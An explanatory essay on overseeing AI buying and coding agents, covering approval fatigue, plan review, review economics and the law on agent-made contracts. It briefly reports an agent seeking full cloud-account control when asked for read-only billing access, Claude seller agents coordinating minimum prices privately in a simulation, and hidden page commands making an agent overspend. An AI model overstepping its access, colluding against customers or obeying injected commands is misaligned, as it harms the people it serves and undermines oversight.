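People who use agents regularly tend to stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

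Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. But 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is weaker evidence of careful oversight. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually trusting from the start, while more cautious users gave up.

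People who review agents' finished work, however, may become less careful over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments on the code became 22 percent less frequent. Over roughly the same months, approval of code written by people fell. Reviewers might have learned that the agents were good, and the agents may also have improved. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality, so they can't separate justified trust from carelessness, though they think the drop in comments points towards carelessness.

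Long use of agents may also erode the skills people need to supervise them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more factory machines do, the less practice operators get, and the less prepared those operators are when the machines fail. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents. A purchasing manager who hasn't haggled for three years may no longer know what a good price looks like. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that developers often train models on people's feedback, so careless approvals could lead the next model to repeat the mistakes. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Their position paper doesn't test whether these measures work on people who oversee buying agents.

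### Approving the whole plan

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests, and describes an alternative called Plan Mode. Claude Code first shows everything it intends to do, and the user can edit or reject the plan before the agent starts. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests.

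This big difference suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch more errors in them. They may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want to add a detail, and Anthropic hasn't published a test with dangerous steps hidden in plans. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they supervised agents before the work, by setting limits and planning with the agent, as well as after it.

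A plan for the bicycle might have the agent search three shops and the local listings for a medium frame, offer $50 at first, go no higher than $70 and never reveal that limit. The buyer could read the plan once, correct the frame size and add a condition about stolen goods. She couldn't do either by approving the agent's messages to sellers one at a time, because no single message would prompt her to consider those points.

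But she approves the plan before the search, when she knows least about what is for sale. If a seller then offers $20 off because of a scratched frame, which the plan doesn't cover, the agent has to recognise that the situation has changed and ask her. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging, though Anthropic accepts that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

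### From code to purchases

Most of this evidence comes from programming, which is unusually easy to supervise. A programmer can run the code, compare it with the old version and undo the change, whereas a purchase binds the buyer once the seller accepts. Anthropic warns that people may be slower to move from approving agents' actions to monitoring them in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Software made up nearly half of the agent actions in its data from business customers, and only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared to be irreversible.

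Interrupting an agent works less well in negotiation than in programming. An experienced programmer can let an agent work for ten minutes and then stop it, but if two agents agree on a price within seconds, nobody has time to step in. A purchasing manager with 200 requests a day will probably get approval fatigue, as programmers do. Somebody who buys one bicycle a year should be less affected, because she gets one prompt, is spending her own money, and can judge a picture of a bicycle more easily than a line of computer code. Her difficulty is that the prompt doesn't show the bicycles the agent rejected.

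### When a review pays for itself

Even an attentive person shouldn't review everything. A review is worth its cost only if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of the review

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5 percent of deals, a reviewer catches half of those mistakes, and each review takes $1 worth of her time. If a mistake costs $30, a review saves 75 cents on average and isn't worth doing. If a mistake costs $300, a review saves $7.50 on average and is clearly worth doing. Reviews break even when a mistake costs $40.

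That figure depends heavily on how alert the reviewer is. If she caught only 13.6 percent of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, a $1 review would be worth its cost only when a mistake would lose more than $147. If she caught 5 percent, the loss would have to exceed $400. But people who catch so few mistakes are probably spending less than $1 worth of time on each review. A 16-second glance costs about 9 cents at $20 an hour, so even with a 13.6 percent catch rate it is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $13. It still shouldn't be mistaken for a proper check.

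The formula leaves out the cost of rejecting good deals. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the displays that led people to stop more unsafe requests also led them to refuse slightly more requests that were safe. If the bicycle buyer wrongly rejects 5 percent of good deals, and each rejection costs her $20, that adds 95 cents on average to the cost of each review. The loss needed to justify a $1 review then rises from $40 to $78. It would rise less if she could ask the agent to try again.

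Reviewing cheap deals can also make people worse at reviewing expensive ones. Suppose a mistake would cost $3,000 on any of ten of the purchasing manager's 200 daily requests, and $30 on any of the other 190. The agent makes mistakes in 5 percent of both groups. If she reviews only the ten, she stays alert and catches half the mistakes, which saves an average of $750 a day. If she reviews all 200 and her catch rate drops to 10 percent, she saves an average of only $178.50 and spends 20 times as long on reviews. In this case, requiring approval for every deal seems stricter but gives much less protection than requiring it only for the large ones.

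### Losses too small to review

The manager is right not to review the 190 small orders, even though mistakes in them cost the firm $285 a day, or about $71,000 over 250 working days, at a 5 percent error rate and $30 a mistake. Reviewing every order would cost $190 a day and prevent only half of the losses, about $143 a day.

Checking a sample of orders can pay because mistakes often share a cause. If she reviews 100 past orders and recognises half the mistakes she sees, she has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. Suppose she finds that the agent has been misreading pack sizes, and correcting this halves its errors. The review cost $100, and the firm now saves $142.50 a day. Even if most of the reviewed orders were fine, the review was worthwhile because it improves later orders.

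Some losses don't show up in any single order. If an agent overpays by $1 on each of a firm's 190 daily orders, the firm loses $190 a day, but no reviewer will object to a $51 order that could have cost $50. The firm could check by randomly assigning orders to two agents and comparing their average prices. If prices vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of about $10, it needs about 1,570 orders for each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $1 difference. The firm could finish this test in 17 working days, but a household that makes 50 purchases a year through agents would need more than 60 years.

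Firms can supervise their agents better than consumers can, regardless of how well those agents negotiate. In Project Deal, people's opinions didn't reliably reflect what a weaker agent cost them, but a large seller can measure a difference of 1 or 2 percent and replace the agent responsible. Consumers could do the same only if somebody pooled their results.

### Which safeguard catches which failure

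None of the experiments above compared approval with spending limits, later samples and independent benchmarks, so the table below is based on how each safeguard works.

| Failure | Approving each deal | Spending limit | Checking a sample later | Independent benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong frame size | Often catches it | No help | Too late for that order | Shows whether it is common |
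| One order for $5,000 instead of $50 | Usually catches it | Blocks it | Will probably miss it | Will probably miss it |
| Every price 2 percent too high | Rarely catches it | No help | Only with prices to compare | Catches it |
| The agent reveals the buyer's limit | Too late | No help | Catches it if messages are kept | Catches it |
| The agent favours sellers who pay commission | Rarely catches it | No help | Only if rejected offers are kept | Only if the test includes commissions |

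Spending limits catch the fewest kinds of failure, but they are the most dependable protection against a single disaster, because they still work when the person supervising is asleep or has stopped checking each order. They also don't depend on the agent's judgement, which matters because reports in 2026 described agents exceeding their authority, including one at Anthropic that sought full control of a cloud account when asked to set up read-only access to billing. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that financial transfers, deletions and outside messages can have different kinds of oversight, but that somebody should explicitly assign one to each. For the bicycle buyer, this could mean a fixed cap on payments, her approval for the final purchase and a filter that keeps her limit out of messages to sellers.

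Checking samples of past deals and testing agents on benchmarks are good ways to find the slow losses that approval misses. A sample comes from the firm's own deals, so it can uncover a problem with one supplier that no general test would include. But the firm needs complete records, and preferably someone other than the person who chose the agent should check them. A benchmark such as Liu's tests of loyalty can compare many agents on identical deals, including deals where the agent should walk away. Consumers could learn things from it that they can't learn from their own few purchases.

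For now, companies test their agents with their own methods and nobody independently verifies the results, as Anthropic acknowledges. Independent results would go out of date as agents changed, so a consumer organisation would have to repeat its test purchases every few weeks. It would also have to buy through the same apps as its members and keep the test products secret from providers, who could otherwise tune their agents to do well on them.

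## Law and court cases: who is bound and who pays

A buyer who misses her agent's mistake before a purchase has to rely on the law afterwards. American states have had rules for deals between programs for over two decades, and in 2024 a United Nations commission adopted a version that covers AI. Anthropic was therefore wrong about contracts when it said after Project Deal that legal frameworks for such agents don't exist yet. The rules settle fairly clearly whether the buyer has to honour the deal, but they do much less to settle whether she can recover her loss from the company that supplied the agent.

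### Contracts that nobody read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, has a rule on contracts made by software. Every American state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule and also applies in New York.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) uses the term *electronic agent* for a program that can act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, as the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* puts it. A program and a person can also form a contract. A buyer whose agent orders a bicycle therefore can't escape the purchase just by showing that she never saw the bicycle. She can still raise the objections that apply to any contract,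 such as fraud.

Section 10 lets people cancel some mistaken orders, for example when a person orders ten bicycles instead of one from a shop's automated system. She can cancel if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if she reports it promptly, returns the goods and has had no benefit from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms, so it has a good reason to show customers a confirmation page.

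But this right covers only mistakes a person makes when dealing with someone else's program. If the buyer's own agent orders ten bicycles, she usually has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. When only one party was mistaken, American courts generally let her cancel only if the mistake was serious, she hadn't taken on the risk of it, and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. A shop could reply that anyone who lets software spend her money takes on that risk. It could also point to a confirmation page, even if only the agent read it.

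UETA's drafters had in mind software that followed preset rules, though they expected that programs might one day learn and left courts room to adapt. The newer *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, published with a guide for legislators by UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on trade law, explicitly covers systems that may respond differently to the same input. It attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system to perform it, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result doesn't by itself prevent the action from being attributed to that person.

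Article 8, which countries can leave out, gives the user a way to escape some unexpected results. The other side can't rely on an agent's action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other side knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it

Suppose a buyer's agent misreads a listing and offers $8,000 for an $80 bicycle. The buyer probably couldn't have expected that offer, and the seller probably should have known that, so under Article 8 the seller can't hold her to the deal. If the agent offers $95, the seller has no reason to suspect a mistake. Article 8 therefore protects people from absurd deals but not from merely bad ones, which human reviewers also tend to miss.

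The protection has other gaps. The parties can agree to exclude article 8, so a shop could try to exclude it in its standard terms, although consumer law might stop it. The model law also has no force until a country enacts it, and it doesn't cover claims against the agent's provider, which are left to other law.

### Why the software owes nobody loyalty

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, therefore excludes computer programs. A program can't agree to take on duties, and it has no money to pay for breaking them.

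Under the Restatement, as Liu reads it, a human shopper would owe the buyer loyalty, confidentiality, candour and diligence, and would have to stay within his authority. He could keep a commission from a seller only if he first told the buyer the important facts and got her consent. Otherwise she could claim the commission. He would also have to pass on information she would want, such as a better offer from another shop.

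Suppose a buyer authorizes a human shopper to spend $100, and he agrees to pay $140. If she gave the shop reason to think he could spend that much, the contract binds her, but she can recover her loss from him. Otherwise, the shop generally can't make her pay and has to pursue the shopper. With an AI agent, there is no shopper to pursue, so the loss has to fall on the buyer, the shop or a company such as the provider.

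The provider is a legal person, so it could in principle be the buyer's agent itself, though courts have yet to settle the point. It holds her instructions and perhaps her payment details, and it may choose which offers she sees, much as a broker does. But it supplies the same software to millions of people, may know nothing about her purchase, and can write terms that deny any duty of loyalty. The argument for such a duty seems strongest when the provider earns money from the sellers it recommends, because the duty exists to prevent divided loyalty.

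### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The law of mistake often depends on what the other side knew, which is hard to establish when the other side is a program. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, a fault cut the exchange off from outside price data. Its systems began closing other customers' positions at the only prices left, which were B2C2's. B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

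Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers on the other side had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set an extreme price for times when the program lacked market data, but he hadn't known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake, and he hadn't set out to exploit such a mistake. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its own terms by reversing the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought any reasonable trader who learned of the prices would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

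The majority's test suits a program that does only what its programmer wrote, but it is much harder to apply to a language model. Suppose a buyer tells her agent only to "find me a bargain". The agent finds a $600 bicycle that a shop has listed for $6, infers that the price is an error, and buys it in two seconds. The developer who trained the model has never thought about this bicycle, and neither the developer nor the buyer knew about the error when the agent agreed to the deal.

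A test based on what the buyer's side *should* have known, as in article 8, seems better for such cases. A court could look at the price and the agent's log without deciding whether software knows anything. Otherwise, people with fast agents could profit from obvious errors by staying ignorant of what their agents do. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on the state of mind of people who use automated systems, but left the question to judges.

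### A firm's responsibility for its chatbot

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) was simpler, because a person had relied on what a company's chatbot told him. Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied afterwards, and Air Canada refused.

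Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, which it said amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, it had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

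The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, so it didn't hold that every promise a chatbot makes becomes a contract. But the reasoning would apply to a shop's agent that wrongly tells a customer she can return a bicycle. It could also make individuals liable. If a seller's agent invents a recent brake repair, the buyer may have a claim against the seller, even if the seller never saw the message.

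Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

### Whether a shop can shut the agent out

An agent may have a buyer's permission to use a shop's website without having the shop's permission. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon said that Perplexity accessed accounts covertly, created security risks and ignored requests to stop. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they don't look at advertising. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered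 Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August 2026. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law, which covers people who access computers without authorisation. The court decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the person who accessed Amazon.

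According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges also worried about turning ordinary users into criminals. American courts are supposed to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The court applied the same reasoning to a similar California law.

The court did not rule that a customer's permission overrides the shop's refusal. In 2016 it had found that the company Power Ventures broke the hacking law by continuing to access Facebook with users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The 2026 panel distinguished that case because it saw Perplexity's users as the ones doing the accessing. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and said its decision "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms for users. Amazon might therefore be able to close a customer's account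 for using an agent, or sue her for breaking its terms. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting in McCarthy's post, adds that a provider could become the one legally responsible if it does too much of the work itself, but nobody yet knows where that limit is.

In *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the law firm Cooley thinks the court's decision may give AI developers some protection. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" in a filing quoted in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

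Amazon then amended its lawsuit, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed parts of the lawsuit but allowed Amazon to continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, which it must still prove (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

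Where the agent runs could matter a lot in the rest of the case. The Ninth Circuit relied on users reaching Amazon through their own computers. If an agent ran on its provider's servers and connected to Amazon from there, Amazon would have a better argument that the provider was accessing its site, though a buyer might not notice the difference. Whoever wins, the hacking law doesn't oblige Amazon to let agents in, so it can still block them by technical means, as it has with Meta's Muse.

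The tool theory also has a disadvantage for the buyer. If the agent's visit to the shop is legally hers, the shop has a good argument that the purchase is hers too.

### Commissions, price coordination and refunds

Consumer law already limits what firms can do through agents, although legislators wrote most of it with people and websites in mind. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide that a firm has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Previously it had to go to court. A shop whose agent misleads customers about refunds could therefore face a large penalty even if each customer lost too little to make suing worthwhile.

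The law on divided loyalty is weaker. EU law requires a trader that offers product searches to disclose when sellers have paid for a higher ranking. This would probably cover some shopping agents, but a provider that discloses the payment can still recommend a worse product. The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules on consumers' "digital assistants" in 2025, according to the draft *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026). Principles that the institute published earlier in the project would attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer while preserving her consumer rights, and would require disclosure of conflicts of interest. These principles have no legal force unless legislators adopt them or firms write them into contracts.

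In competition law, the main test of whether rivals' pricing is illegal is whether they agreed on it. If selling agents use a private channel to set minimum prices, as Claude agents did in Anthropic's simulation, this looks like an ordinary cartel. If they only match prices on a public list, American law usually permits it because each firm may respond to its rivals independently, even though customers can end up paying the same high price. Under European Commission guidelines from 2023, a firm can't escape liability for illegal pricing because an algorithm set the prices, but somebody still has to show that the pricing was illegal.

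Recent American measures focus on software that several competitors share. Since January 2026, California has prohibited firms from using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the algorithm's prices. In November 2025, RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed to a proposed settlement with the US Department of Justice that would stop it from using competing landlords' current private data to set rents. Neither measure would clearly stop separate agents from learning, without contact, that cutting prices is unprofitable.

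Refund rights vary more between countries than the rules on forming contracts do. Consumers in the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and since June 2026 traders have had to provide an online cancellation function. The right applies even if the buyer didn't choose the item herself, so it can undo many of an agent's mistakes. Exceptions include personalised goods and concert tickets for a fixed date. American federal law gives online shoppers no comparable general right.

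### An agent with a $100 limit spends $140

Suppose a buyer in the United States tells her agent to spend at most $100 on a concert ticket. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $140. The seller charged its normal price and never saw the limit.

The contract probably binds her for the full $140. She chose to use the agent, section 14 doesn't require her to have seen the purchase, and the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. Article 8 of the UN model law wouldn't help her even if her state had enacted it, because the seller couldn't have known that she didn't expect the price.

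The result could have been different if the agent had shown the seller a signed mandate with a $100 limit, because the seller would have known that the purchase exceeded the buyer's permission. So a buyer who hides her limit to protect her bargaining power weakens her legal position.

Next she could dispute the charge with her card issuer. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but a charge counts as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual or apparent authority to use the card and the cardholder got no benefit from it. She gave the agent access to the card on purpose, so the issuer would probably reject her claim, and going to the concert would weaken her case further. Her claim would be much stronger if the payment permission itself had a $100 cap and the payment system failed to enforce it.

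That leaves the provider, against which she may have a claim for breach of contract or misleading advertising if it advertised that its agent never exceeds a spending limit. Without such a promise, the provider's terms may exclude or cap its liability, and American courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. A buyer in the UK who had paid for the service would be better placed, because the provider would have to use reasonable care and couldn't exclude that duty. The EU's new rules on defective products, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, wouldn't help, because they compensate for injury and for damage to property or data. The European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

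| What the records show | Who probably bears the extra $40 |
|---|---|
| She approved the ticket at $140 | The buyer |
| The agent ignored a limit that only it could see | The buyer, unless she has a claim against the provider |
| The seller received the $100 limit and charged $140 anyway | The seller |
| The payment permission had a $100 cap that failed | The card issuer or another payment company |
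| Hidden commands on the seller's page made the agent overspend | The seller, if she can prove it |

Her loss is $40 if the agent could have bought an identical ticket for $100, but it may differ if every ticket cost more than that. An agent that followed her instructions would then have bought nothing, and she would still have her $140. If she can resell the ticket for $110, she has lost $30. If she can neither use nor resell it, she has lost all $140.

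To prove any of this, she needs the exact instruction and the time she gave it. "Spend at most $100" could be disputed if the ticket cost $98 and the rest of the charge was fees. She also needs the agent's log, any approval request she answered, the payment limit, what the seller received, and the prices of other tickets at the time. Moffatt had a screenshot of his conversation with the chatbot, but the ticket buyer's most important evidence is probably on the servers of the provider, the company she wants to sue. She should also report the mistake immediately, since keeping quiet and using the ticket could look like accepting the purchase.

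Even a good claim may not be worth making. If she values her time at $20 an hour, two hours of paperwork cost as much as the $40 she hopes to recover. Moffatt's dispute took well over a year from his booking to the decision.

A provider could avoid most of these disputes by promising to refund anything its agent spends above the customer's limit. It already has records of the limit and the amount spent, so it could pay without an investigation. If the agent overspent by $40 on one purchase in 200, the promise would cost an average of 20 cents per purchase. It would also give the provider a reason to fix the agent.
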